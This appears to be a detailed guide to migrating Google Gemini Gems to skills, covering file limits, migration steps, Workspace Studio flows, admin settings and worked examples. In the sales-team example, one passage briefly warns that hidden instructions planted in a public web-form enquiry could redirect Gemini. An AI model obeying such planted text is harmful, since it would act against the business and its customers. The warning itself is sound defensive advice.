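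Sometimes Gemini picks the right skill but doesn't do what the skill's author wanted, because the instructions give information instead of saying what to do. In the talk that AI Engineer covered, Schmid recommended stating both what to do and when to do it. For example, "The museum prefers short sentences" could become "When editing a newsletter item, split every sentence longer than 25 words," so that Gemini doesn't have to decide how to handle a long sentence.

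### Skills in Google's other products

Google uses the word "skill" in several products, and advice about one doesn't always apply to another.

| Product | What a skill is there | Where it works |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | A saved prompt | On the open web page and any other tabs the user selects |
| Gemini Spark, now Tasks | Instructions for part of a longer job | In tasks, including scheduled ones |
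| Gemini chat | Instructions for a repeated job | In any chat |
| Gemini Enterprise | A SKILL.md file, with optional scripts and other files | In a company's Gemini assistant |
| Workspace Studio | A preset addition to a prompt | In Studio, in automated flows and in Gemini in Workspace |

The skills in Chrome are the simplest. Ismail (2026) announced them in *Turn your best AI prompts into one-click tools in Chrome* on 14 April, more than five months before skills reached Gemini chat. A user who has asked how to make a recipe vegan can save that prompt and run it on the next recipe by typing a slash or clicking the plus button. A skill can also use several tabs, for instance to compare the specifications of three laptops. At launch, Chrome's skills worked only on computers with the browser set to American English.

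Chrome has its own page for managing these skills. Google's *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* mentions a command on that page for copying a skill's instructions, which would be a quick way to reuse a good prompt as a skill in Gemini chat. An article from April about "Gemini skills" is probably about the Chrome version, so its directions won't help someone replace a Gem.

Spark and Gemini chat are much closer to each other. Google now says on its Spark help page that people who cancel their subscription can still use skills in their chats, so the two appear to share one collection. In a chat, a skill runs only after someone sends a message, but Spark can run one as a scheduled task. Su has a skill for writing a weekly report and a schedule that runs it every Monday at 9:30, after the sales teams have updated their figures. An event, such as the arrival of a certain email, can also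 start a scheduled task.

People can also create skills in Workspace Studio, Google's tool for building flows. According to Google's *Allow people to use skills in Studio and Gemini in Workspace*, these skills work in Studio, in a flow's "Ask Gemini" step and in Gemini in Workspace. In November, GadgetBond's *Google Workspace gets custom AI skills across its apps* (2026) reported that Google was releasing custom skills across Studio, Gmail, Docs, Slides, Drive and Chat. Google's instructions describe creating these skills in Studio, so someone who has made a skill in the Gemini app should check that it appears in Gmail or Docs before relying on it there.

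## Moving a Gem in a personal account

Google will remove Gems from personal accounts on 17 December 2026, and owners have been unable to edit them since 17 November. Google turns each Gem into a draft skill for its owner to review. If the Gem is only a few paragraphs of text, the draft needs just a quick check. Gems with large files, a recording or a tool such as Deep Research need repairs, and their owners may permanently lose some of the files unless they save them first.

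### The two dates

Siddiqui (2026), in *Google adds file attachments and sharing to Gemini Skills*, reported both dates on the day of the freeze. As of 5 December, there was no sign that Google had changed them. On 17 November, users lost only the ability to edit Gems, though anyone who remembers the September banner may think the deadline passed that day. Companies and schools have until 2027.

Teenagers may be able to keep their Gems longer. Schock (2026) writes in *Gems-Aus* that the dates apply first to adults' personal accounts. This needs confirming, because a note on the page discloses that Schock used AI to produce the article. It is plausible, though, because Google limits skills to adults and so can't turn a teenager's Gem into one. It is still safer for teenagers to save their Gems' instructions now.

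### What transfers and what doesn't

Siddiqui lists what Google carries over and what skills don't support. The table's last column adds what an owner can do about each.

| Part of the Gem | Does it transfer? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Yes | Remove anything that no longer applies, such as "in this Gem" |
| Description | Yes | Rewrite it to say when Gemini should use the skill |
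| Sharing permissions | Yes | Ask one recipient to try the skill |
| Supported files, up to 100 MB in total | Yes | Check that every file is there |
| Files beyond 100 MB in total | No | Shrink them or divide them between skills |
| Files from GitHub, a site where programmers store code | No | Copy the parts Gemini needs into a document |
| Audio and video | No | Attach a transcript |
| Compressed archives, such as ZIP files | No | Unpack them and attach the contents |
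| Old Office files (.doc, .xls, .ppt) | No | Save them in a newer format |
| Canvas, Deep Research, Guided Learning, video and music generation | No | Use the tool separately |

The description needs careful wording because Gemini uses it to choose a skill. A description like "My newsletter thing" was harmless in a Gem but is too vague for a skill.

Siddiqui's list of lost formats probably isn't complete. In 2024, Google said that Gems accepted several less common document types, including .dot (an old Word template), RTF and HWP, which is widely used in South Korea. The list includes none of these. The .dot format is as old as .doc, so .dot files are probably lost too. Anyone who relies on one of these formats can check whether the file appears in the draft skill.

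Old conversations with a Gem aren't listed among the things that transfer either. Copying any good answers into a document is safer than assuming they will still be in the chat history in January.

### The 100 MB limit

A skill can have up to 100 MB of attached files in total. That is plenty for text, since even a long report saved as a Word document rarely exceeds a few megabytes. Scanned books, catalogues and slide decks full of photographs use up the limit much faster.

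When Google introduced knowledge files for Gems in November 2024, users could upload ten files at a time of up to 100 MB each, or 1,000 MB in total, ten times what fits in a skill. It isn't clear whether Google later changed the limit for Gems, but it did start accepting more types of file. The 2024 announcement covered only documents and spreadsheets, while the formats that owners are now losing include audio and video.

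Few people are likely to have had a gigabyte of files in a Gem, but just two 60 MB files now exceed the new 100 MB total, even though each would have been well within the old limit for a single file.

Moving the files to Google Drive probably won't help, because the limit also covers files attached from there. Putting them in a ZIP file won't help either, because skills in the Gemini app don't accept ZIP files as attachments. Gemini Enterprise accepts a whole skill as a ZIP file, but Google Cloud allows no more than 100 files and limits their total size to 100 MB, both before and after unpacking.

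### The move, step by step

Steps 1 and 2 come first because they save things that will disappear with the Gem on 17 December. Anyone who wants to compare the old Gem directly with the new skill in step 5 also has to do so by that date. An owner who skips that comparison can leave everything after step 2 until January if necessary.

1. **List the Gems.** In the Gemini web app, "Explore Gems" on the left opens the page with the owner's Gems. For each one, note whether it has files, whether it uses a special tool and who else uses it. Gems from other people may be missing: according to Google's help page, a shared Gem joins the list only after the recipient has opened and used it. It is therefore worth searching old emails for links to Gems.

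2. **Save the instructions and files.** Click "View" beside each Gem and copy its name, description and instructions into a document. Then download the knowledge files, starting with those that skills don't support. Files that came from a computer are most at risk, since the Gem may hold the only copy left. A file attached from Google Drive should still be in Drive after the Gem has gone, but the list ought to record which one it was.

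3. **Open each draft skill.** Skills are under "Customize" and then "Skills" in the Gemini web app. Guides from September and early October, including Gangwar's, direct readers to the settings instead. The draft may have a slightly different name from the Gem, because the names of skills can't contain spaces. If there is no draft, the owner can create the skill by hand from the copy saved in step 2.

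4. **Repair what is missing.** Compare the draft with the list, attach converted versions of any files that didn't transfer, and rewrite the description. Google is releasing the option to attach files from Drive gradually, so an owner who can't find it yet can attach a copy from a computer and replace it later.

5. **Send the same three requests to the old Gem and the new skill.** Start a new chat for each, so that Gemini can't draw on an earlier answer, and call the skill by name, so that a weak description doesn't affect the result.

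6. **Correct the skill and tell other people.** Once the answers are good enough, share the skill and replace old links to the Gem in bookmarks, documents and emails. Those links will presumably stop working on 17 December.

The first two steps are worth doing for every Gem, but the rest only for Gems the owner still uses.

For most Gems, good test requests would be an everyday job, a question that only a knowledge file can answer, and something that tests a rule. For the museum's newsletter editor from the earlier examples, these might be a normal news item, an item containing a term with an unusual spelling in the style guide, and a 40-word sentence. The two sets of answers won't match word for word, since Gemini can phrase an answer differently each time even with identical instructions, but both should follow the rules. If the Gem splits the 40-word sentence and the skill doesn't, either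 the draft has lost part of the Gem's instructions or Gemini is interpreting the draft differently.

Comparing the skill with the Gem only works if the Gem still responds. Read-only should mean that its owner can use it but not change it. If the Gem no longer responds, the owner can send the skill a request from an old conversation with the Gem and compare the two answers. The owner can also get an answer to compare by pasting the Gem's saved instructions into an ordinary chat, followed by the request and any files it needs, which is much the same as what the Gem did automatically.

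There is little independent evidence about how well Google converts Gems. *Gemini アプリの「スキル」、他のユーザーとの共有に対応。Google ドライブのファイルやノートブックも追加可能に* (2026), from HelenTech, a Japanese site about Google's products, comes closest. It reports a test on 17 November in which attaching Drive files and sharing skills both worked in a personal account and a Workspace account. This is useful because Google was still releasing both features, but the test covered new skills, not converted Gems. Owners must judge the conversion from their own drafts, and they can make a direct comparison only until 17 December.

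### A worked example

Suppose the museum's volunteer coordinator has a Gem called "Tour guide helper", which new guides use to prepare. This invented example uses real limits. The Gem's instructions are to answer only from the attached files and name the file used. Its knowledge files are four 30 MB PDF exhibition catalogues, an old Word file of visitor rules called rules.doc, and a 40-minute recording of a talk by the curator.

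The instructions and description transfer. The catalogues are in a format that skills support, but they are too large together:

4 × 30 MB = 120 MB

That is 20 MB over the limit. Three catalogues would fit, at 90 MB, but it isn't clear whether Google would transfer three or none, or which it would leave out, so the coordinator has to check whether each one is in the draft. The rules and the recording won't transfer, whatever their size.

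| File | Problem | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four PDF catalogues | 20 MB over the limit | Reduce each to 24 MB | Slightly less detailed pictures |
| rules.doc | Old Office format | Save it as a .docx file or a Google Doc | A few minutes, including a look at the layout |
| Recording of the talk | Audio | Attach a transcript | Time spent correcting names |

Shrinking each catalogue by 20%, to 24 MB, brings their total to 96 MB and leaves 4 MB for the rules and the transcript. Photographs usually account for most of a catalogue's size, so exporting the PDF again with lower-quality pictures will often save more than that. The text matters far more than sharp pictures, unless guides ask Gemini about details in the paintings.

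If they do, the coordinator could make two skills, one for the painting catalogues and one for the sculpture catalogues, with 60 MB of files in each. Pathak has shown that people can use several skills in one chat, so a guide could still call both. But this is worse for most purposes. Answering a question about everything the museum owns by one artist requires all four catalogues, and a guide who calls only one skill may get half an answer that looks complete. Both skills would also need the visitor rules. If the coordinator keeps these in one Google Doc and attaches it to both, there will be only one copy to update.

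At 150 words a minute, a 40-minute talk has about 6,000 words, so a plain-text transcript will take up less than a twentieth of a megabyte. Gemini or another transcription program can produce a first version, but somebody who knows the collection should check it, because transcription software often gets artists' names wrong. The transcript won't capture the curator's tone of voice, but that hardly matters for facts and dates.

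Files are the main risk with this Gem, so all three test requests should be about them:

- When did the museum buy the painting on the cover of the fourth catalogue?
- Where should visitors leave a pram?
- Which object did the curator nearly leave out of the exhibition, and why?

Each answer is in only one file. It helps to choose facts that Gemini couldn't guess. "May visitors use flash?" would be a poor test, since most museums forbid flash and Gemini would probably say so without seeing the rules. If the skill answers the first and third questions correctly but gives vague advice about prams, the coordinator knows that the rules are missing or Gemini didn't open them.

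### Gems that used a special tool

Canvas, Deep Research and Guided Learning don't work inside skills yet. Canvas is a panel beside the chat for editing documents or code, Deep Research looks through many sources and writes a long report, and Guided Learning teaches a subject step by step instead of just giving the answer. Skills can't generate video or music either. Siddiqui's "yet" suggests that Google may add some of these features at an unspecified later date.

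For Deep Research, the most reliable workaround is to use the tool without a skill. *New AI-Powered Features in the Gemini App*, a 2025 guide from the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, describes how to start a new chat and click the Deep Research button. The user then pastes the old Gem's instructions above the question. This restores nearly everything except the convenience, because the user has to find the instructions and attach any files each time. If that takes a minute, it adds up to less than an hour a year for a weekly report, but it would be a serious nuisance for someone who does it ten times a day.

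Another option is to have Deep Research write the report from a plain question, then use a skill to put it into the format the user wants, such as a one-page summary with a list of risks. The user may need to copy the report into a new chat first. This keeps the instructions in a skill, but they affect only the final text, so a rule such as "use only sources from the past two years" has to go into the research question.

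Canvas is easier to replace. The skill can write the text in the chat, and the user can move it to a Google Doc for editing. This adds a step for each document, and Gemini may not have the skill's instructions when the user asks it for changes there. A Google Doc can't run code, so people who used Canvas to build small programs or web pages are better off opening Canvas in an ordinary chat and pasting in the instructions, as with Deep Research.

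A tutor Gem can keep some of what Guided Learning did by having its method in the instructions:

> Teach me one step at a time. Ask me a question after each step and wait for my answer. If I get it wrong, give me a hint, and don't give me the solution until I have tried twice.

This skill imitates the style of teaching but nothing else that Google has built into the tool. It also needs a longer test than three requests, because a skill is less certain than a Gem to stay in effect for a whole conversation. Using it for fifteen minutes of a real lesson would show whether Gemini is still waiting for answers by the end.

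For video and music, a skill can write the prompt. Someone with a Gem for short product videos could keep the rules about style and length in a skill, use the skill to write a description of the next video, and paste the description into a chat where video generation is available. The user has to repeat these steps for every new version.

### Files that stay up to date

ケータイ Watch's *グーグルの「Gemini」、スキルの共有やGoogleドライブなどからのファイル追加に順次対応* (2026) dates Google's announcement of the new file options to 16 November, the day before the freeze. Users can now add files to a skill from Google Drive, Google Photos, their device and Gemini Notebook, where people collect sources for Gemini to work from. Gemini refers to these files whenever it runs the skill.

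In a skill, files from Drive and Gemini Notebook update automatically, whereas in 2024 Gems offered this only for Google Docs and Sheets. A file uploaded from a computer is still a fixed copy, so its owner has to replace it after each change.

Knowledge files whose contents change, such as a price list or a staff handbook, are worth moving to Drive before attaching them. Users then don't have to upload the file again after each change, which people tend to forget.

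Automatic updating has a drawback when several people can edit the file. If a colleague deletes the section on dates from the style guide, the skill stops following those rules, even though nobody has edited the skill itself. Wording that must not change, such as a legal notice, is safer as a fixed copy.

### Sharing a skill

The owner shares a skill from the Skills page of the Gemini web app and gives each person "View" or "Edit" permission. Someone with "View" can use the skill, and someone with "Edit" can also change it. The recipient gets an email, reviews the skill and installs it. After that, Gemini can use it automatically, or the recipient can call it with the @ sign. HelenTech notes that people can't yet share skills or manage access to them in the mobile app.

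Permission to use a skill doesn't include permission to open its Drive files. The owner has to share those separately in Drive. This is easy to overlook because when people shared a Gem, Google prompted them to share its attached files too.

Suppose the museum's editor shares the newsletter skill with a volunteer but forgets to share the style guide. The skill still corrects the volunteer's grammar, because those rules are in its instructions. But Gemini presumably can't read the guide, so it doesn't apply the museum's preferred spellings. The volunteer may never have seen the right result and so wouldn't suspect a problem. The editor won't notice either, because the skill works in the editor's own account. To prevent this, the editor can open the document in Drive, click "Share" and add the volunteer as a viewer. The volunteer can then check that it worked by making a request that depends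 on the guide.

The same check makes sense for a Gem that other people have used. Its sharing permissions transfer to the draft skill, but the recipients may still have to install the skill. The owner should tell them about the change before the old link stops working.

Gems shared by link may take more work to move. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* explains how an owner could copy a link to a Gem, open it to a wider group, or transfer the Gem to somebody else, but the November reports on skills describe only invitations to individual people. A choir that had posted a link to its practice-planner Gem on its website, for example, may have to invite its members one by one or publish the instructions as text for each member to paste into a skill.

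"View" permission is enough for most recipients. Granting "Edit" requires more caution than it did with a Gem, because a change to a Gem affected people only when they opened it, whereas Gemini may apply a skill in any chat where it seems relevant. If an editor's changes reach everyone who has installed the skill, a careless edit could affect people who weren't thinking about the skill.

### Mini-apps from Opal

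Opal is a Google Labs experiment for building small apps by describing them in ordinary language. These apps appear in the Gemini web app as "Gems from Google Labs", according to Google's *Create & manage AI mini-apps or custom workflows as Gems*, but they are not Gems in the sense used here. Only adults with personal accounts could make these apps.

Opal was also due to close in November 2026, and its apps do not migrate to skills, so no draft will appear for their owners. An owner who can still open an app should copy the prompt from each step straight away.

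Whether a skill can replace the app depends on what the app did. An app that took a list of ingredients and returned a recipe is easy to rebuild, because a skill can do the same in a chat. An app with several steps may need a skill for each step, which the user calls in turn. If people used the app through its own page of boxes and buttons, a skill can preserve the instructions but not the page.

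## Moving Gems in companies and schools

People can still use and edit Gems in accounts that an employer or school manages. Google plans to switch Gems off on 1 March 2027 for businesses and on 1 June 2027 for schools. It will turn any remaining Gems into draft skills, as it has in personal accounts. It won't repair the automated flows that depend on Gems, so somebody has to find and rebuild them by hand.

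### The timetable and the October delay

Google announced its dates for organisations on 30 September. The table compares the plan, as McNeal reported it, with events up to early December.

| Date | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5 October 2026 | Skills start to reach Workspace apps such as Gmail and Docs | The release was under way by 10 November |
| 13 October 2026 | Skills start to reach the Gemini app | Google postponed the release, then started it by 16 October |
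| 17 November 2026 | Gems move to the Gemini app's settings, where people can still create, edit and use them | No reported change |
| 1 March 2027 | Gems end for businesses | Still to come |
| 1 June 2027 | Gems end for schools, including in Google Classroom | Still to come |

The 2027 dates may slip, because HelenTech's *Google、「Gem」から「スキル」への移行スケジュールを公表。Workspace は10 月 5 日から展開開始* (2026) describes them as the earliest dates on which Gems could stop working. It is still safer to plan for them.

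Press reports disagree about the deadline for schools. *Gemini Skills rollout has hit a speed bump for some users* (Mehta, 2026) gives schools the same March deadline as businesses. McNeal and HelenTech both list 1 June, a date from Google's own timetable, so June is almost certainly right. Administrators can check for later changes on their Google help page, *About the transition from Gems to skills*.

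On 14 October, Mehta reported that Google had postponed the release of skills in the Gemini app for Workspace accounts without giving a new date. Google said it wanted a "safe and reliable" rollout. Mehta couldn't tell whether Google was fixing a serious fault or making way for a new model, Gemini 4 Argon, and Google doesn't seem to have explained since.

Releasebot's *Google Workspace Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints Google's weekly summaries, shows that the release had begun by 16 October and that Google still planned to finish it in mid-November. Sharing and files from Google Drive weren't ready, although Google called them "critical features". Teams had no built-in way to share a Gemini app skill until the week of 16 November, when both features arrived.

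Skills in the Workspace apps took longer. According to HelenTech, organisations that take new features immediately should have had them between 5 and 12 October, and the rest between 19 October and mid-November. But GadgetBond reported the release as news on 10 November, and Google's summary three days later described it as under way. A business that expected 21 weeks to rebuild its flows before 1 March therefore got about 16. Google does not appear to have moved the deadline to make up for the delay.

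### Flows that use the "Ask a Gem" step

Flows in Workspace Studio, Google's automation tool, can use a Gem through a step called "Ask a Gem". Existing steps still run, but nobody can create new ones. Flows that contain this step will stop working on the day Gems end.

Someone who deletes an "Ask a Gem" step from an old flow by mistake may not be able to put it back, so it is best to leave the old flow alone and build its replacement separately.

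Google's automatic conversion won't help with flows, because it puts the draft skills in the Gemini app, but flows use skills made in Studio. The usual replacement is an "Ask Gemini" step, which can use a Studio skill. If only one flow needs the instructions, pasting them into the step's prompt is simpler and leaves no skill to maintain.

The files should cause little trouble. When Google introduced the step in April, the step accepted Gems with knowledge files from Drive, but Gems with Google Photos or other types of file didn't appear in Studio. The documents a flow's Gem relies on should therefore already be in Drive, where the new step can use them.

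Two mistakes are easy to make when replacing the step. The first is leaving later steps pointed at the old step's variable, a placeholder that the flow fills with the step's answer each time it runs. The new step has its own variable, so any later step that inserted the Gem's answer into an email needs to point to the new one.

The second concerns what Gemini may read. Google's *Tips to use AI steps in flows* says that by default both steps can use the web and everything in Workspace that the user can open, including email, Chat messages and Drive files. If the old step was limited to fewer sources, its replacement will presumably start with the default, and somebody will have to restrict it again.

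### Gems in Google Classroom

Schools also lose Gems in Google Classroom, where teachers set and collect work, and in other companies' learning systems that connect to Gemini through LTI, a standard for linking teaching tools. One school district's guide, *Workspace Studio Google Classroom Docs Slides Sheets Drive*, lists Gems among the "teacher-led AI learning experiences for students". A history teacher might give students a Gem to quiz them on the causes of the First World War.

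Neither McNeal nor HelenTech mentions a direct replacement for a Gem that pupils open in Classroom. Studio skills won't work for most pupils, because Google blocks AI features in Studio for users whose school has marked them as under 18. If a teacher shares a flow with such a pupil, Google removes its AI steps when the pupil opens it.

Two other tools can do part of what the history teacher's Gem did. In early November, Google began letting teachers add Guided Learning, its step-by-step teaching mode, to any Classroom assignment. That would be a suitable substitute if the Gem mainly asked questions and gave hints. If the Gem was useful mainly because it answered from the teacher's own documents, a teacher-led Gemini Notebook in Classroom is a closer match. Since October, teachers have been able to see summaries of how pupils use an assigned notebook.

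The June date is awkward for some schools. In England, for instance, it falls during the summer exam season, when pupils may be relying on a revision Gem. Teachers there would do better to replace it with a skill during the Easter holidays than to wait for Google to remove it.

### Skills that need making twice

Skills don't sync between the Gemini app and the Workspace apps. Someone who wants the same skill in a Gemini chat and in the Docs side panel has to create it in both places. This is less convenient than Gems, which have worked in both since Google added them to the side panel in July 2025.

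| | Skill in the Gemini app | Skill made in Workspace Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Gemini chats | Studio, "Ask Gemini" steps and Gemini in apps such as Gmail and Docs |
| Who can have it | All Workspace customers | Customers with certain editions |
| What happens to old Gems | Google turns them into drafts | Somebody has to rebuild them |

Many skills are needed in only one place. Google gives the example of a Studio skill that compares a new invoice with the latest ones in the user's inbox and points out discrepancies. An accounts clerk would use it next to the email, so a copy in the Gemini app would only be one more thing to update.

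If a team needs both skills, the main risk is that someone changes one and forgets the other. Keeping the rules in one Google Doc that both use reduces this risk.

### Which editions include skills

Skills in Studio and the Workspace apps are more restricted than those in the Gemini app, and the editions that include them differ from those that include "Ask a Gem".

| Edition or add-on | "Ask a Gem" step | Studio skills |
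|---|---|---|
| Business Starter, Standard and Plus | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise Standard and Plus | Yes | Yes |
| Enterprise Starter | Not listed | Yes, according to HelenTech |
| AI Expanded Access add-on | Yes | Yes, according to HelenTech |
| Google AI Pro for Education add-on | Yes | Yes |
| Education Fundamentals, Standard and Plus, without an add-on | Yes | Not listed |
| Teaching and Learning add-on | Yes | Not listed |

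Google's own page for administrators leaves out Enterprise Starter and AI Expanded Access, so customers with either should check before planning around Studio skills.

The gap matters most to schools. A school with Education Plus and no AI add-on could build a flow around a Gem, but it isn't listed as eligible for the skills that would replace the Gem. Instead of buying the add-on just for that, the school could paste the Gem's instructions into an "Ask Gemini" step and link to the Drive files the Gem used. This should give much the same result, provided the school's edition includes that step.

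### What administrators can control and see

Administrators manage Studio skills in the Google Admin console, under Apps > Google Workspace > Workspace Studio. They need the Service Settings privilege. The "Create and use skills" setting turns the feature on or off for everyone, for an organisational unit (often a department) or for a chosen group. A group's setting overrides the unit's, and a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect. Turning skills off also stops people using the ones they have already made.

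A separate setting, "Sharing outside your domain", controls whether people can share Studio skills with outsiders. Google's *Allow people to share skills externally* explains that anyone who receives a skill by link gets a copy of it, including text the owner typed, email addresses and links to Drive files. The recipient can't open those files without permission, but the instructions may still reveal confidential information, such as the largest discount a salesperson may offer. Most companies have good reason to keep this setting off unless a team asks for it.

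In November, Google added a setting called "Collaboration steps", which controls whether flows can share information with other people or change shared files. When it is off, a flow can't send a colleague an email or post in a Chat space. An administrator who turns it off as a precaution could stop useful flows unrelated to Gems.

Google's logs for Workspace Studio record when people create, edit, share and run skills, and when they change a skill's sharing settings or make it public. Administrators can check them to see whether anybody is using a new skill. If they need the conversations themselves, for a legal request for example, they can use Google Vault, Google's archive and search tool. Since October, Vault has let them filter and export conversations with Gemini in Gmail, Docs and other Workspace apps.

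In mid-October, Google's help menu for administrators had a page on turning Gem sharing on or off, but no equivalent page for skills in the Gemini app. Google has since made those skills shareable, so administrators may want to check the menu again before staff start sharing them.

### A procedure for administrators

A business can use December to find its Gems and flows, January to rebuild them and February to run the new versions. Schools have three months longer than businesses to do this.

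1. **Find the Gems and flows.** Start in Google Drive, which holds the shared Gems. Private Gems won't be there, and only their owners can report them. Ask staff for every flow with an "Ask a Gem" step as well. When Google (2025) launched Studio, it let people share a flow for others to copy, and every copy needs its own repair.

2. **Give each one an owner.** The owner decides whether to keep it, and tests the replacement. Look first for Gems belonging to people who have left or are about to leave, because Google's draft may end up in an account that nobody opens. Transfer those Gems or copy their contents now.

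3. **Set access and sharing.** Turn on Studio skills for the teams that need them, decide about outside sharing, and check that "Collaboration steps" allows what the flows do. If staff are nervous about the change, start with one department.

4. **Rebuild.** Make a skill in the Gemini app for people who use the Gem in chats, and one in Studio for flows and Workspace apps. The file limits and checks for personal accounts are a good starting point for the first. Build new flows beside the old ones.

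5. **Test.** Studio allows a test run before a flow goes live. Use real past cases and compare the results with the Gem's. If a run fails, Google's *Troubleshoot issues with flows* recommends looking at the flow's activity feed for bad data and at the faulty step for an error message.

6. **Tell users and switch over.** Tell them the date, the new skill's name and whom to ask for help. Then turn off the old flows and delete the Gems they used.

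A team that has already made its own skill can avoid a nearly identical duplicate by deleting the old Gem before the final day, when Google will convert any that remain. Having both would be a small nuisance because Gemini might pick the wrong one.

Waiting for the automatic drafts is reasonable for a Gem that one person uses occasionally, but risky for a shared Gem. Because 1 March is a Monday, the team could start the week with an unchecked draft instead of its Gem.

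### A sales team with one Gem and two flows

Suppose the sales manager at an office-furniture company owns a Gem called "Pitch writer" and has shared it with eight salespeople, who use it in the Gemini app to prepare for calls. Its instructions set the tone of a pitch, and its knowledge files are a price list and a product guide, both in Drive.

Two flows also depend on the Gem. When a customer fills in the enquiry form on the company's website, the first uses the Gem to write a pitch and saves it as a draft email. Every Friday, the second uses the Gem to suggest ideas for following up that week's enquiries and posts them in the team's Chat space. The manager asks around and finds that two salespeople have their own copies of the enquiry flow, so there are four flows to replace.

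| What the team has now | What replaces it |
|---|---|
| The Gem, for preparing calls | A "pitch-writer" skill in the Gemini app, shared with eight people |
| The enquiry flow and its two copies | Three new flows with an "Ask Gemini" step and a Studio skill |
| The Friday flow | A new flow with the same Studio skill |

The manager copies the Gem's instructions into a Google Doc called "Pitch rules" and makes both skills from it. Each skill uses this Doc, the price list and the product guide. The manager shares all three files in Drive with the salespeople.

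The enquiry flow needs a careful prompt. Gemini doesn't know what happened in the flow's other steps, so "write a reply to this customer" would leave it without a customer. The manager adds the Studio skill to the "Ask Gemini" step and writes this, with variables from the form in place of the words in brackets:

> Write a pitch in reply to this enquiry from (company name): (text of the enquiry). Take every price from our price list. If the list doesn't give a price, say that a salesperson will confirm it.

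The next step puts Gemini's answer in a draft email so that a salesperson can check it before it is sent. If Gemini can read everything in the manager's account, a pitch could include a discount that the manager offered somebody else by email last week. Google advises people to review such answers before they leave the organisation, which takes only a minute here. The form is also open to the public, so somebody could hide instructions for Gemini in an enquiry. Studio stops a run if it detects this, but it may miss some attempts.

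For the test, the manager chooses an old enquiry about 40 chairs. The price list gives £85 a chair, with 10% off orders of 25 or more:

40 × £85 = £3,400, less £340 = £3,060

If the new flow quotes £3,060, Gemini has probably read the list and applied the discount. A quote of £3,400 means it missed the discount, and a vague promise of "competitive prices" suggests it never opened the list. The manager also tries an enquiry about a desk the company no longer sells, to see whether Gemini makes up a price.

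The old and new enquiry flows can run together for a week, since the only drawback is a second draft for each customer. If both Friday flows posted in Chat, everything would appear twice, so the new one emails its ideas to the manager until the switch. After that it posts in Chat, which works only if the administrator has allowed collaboration steps.

The two salespeople then replace their old copies with the new enquiry flow and test it from their own accounts, because a flow that works for the manager may fail for them if they can't open the price list.
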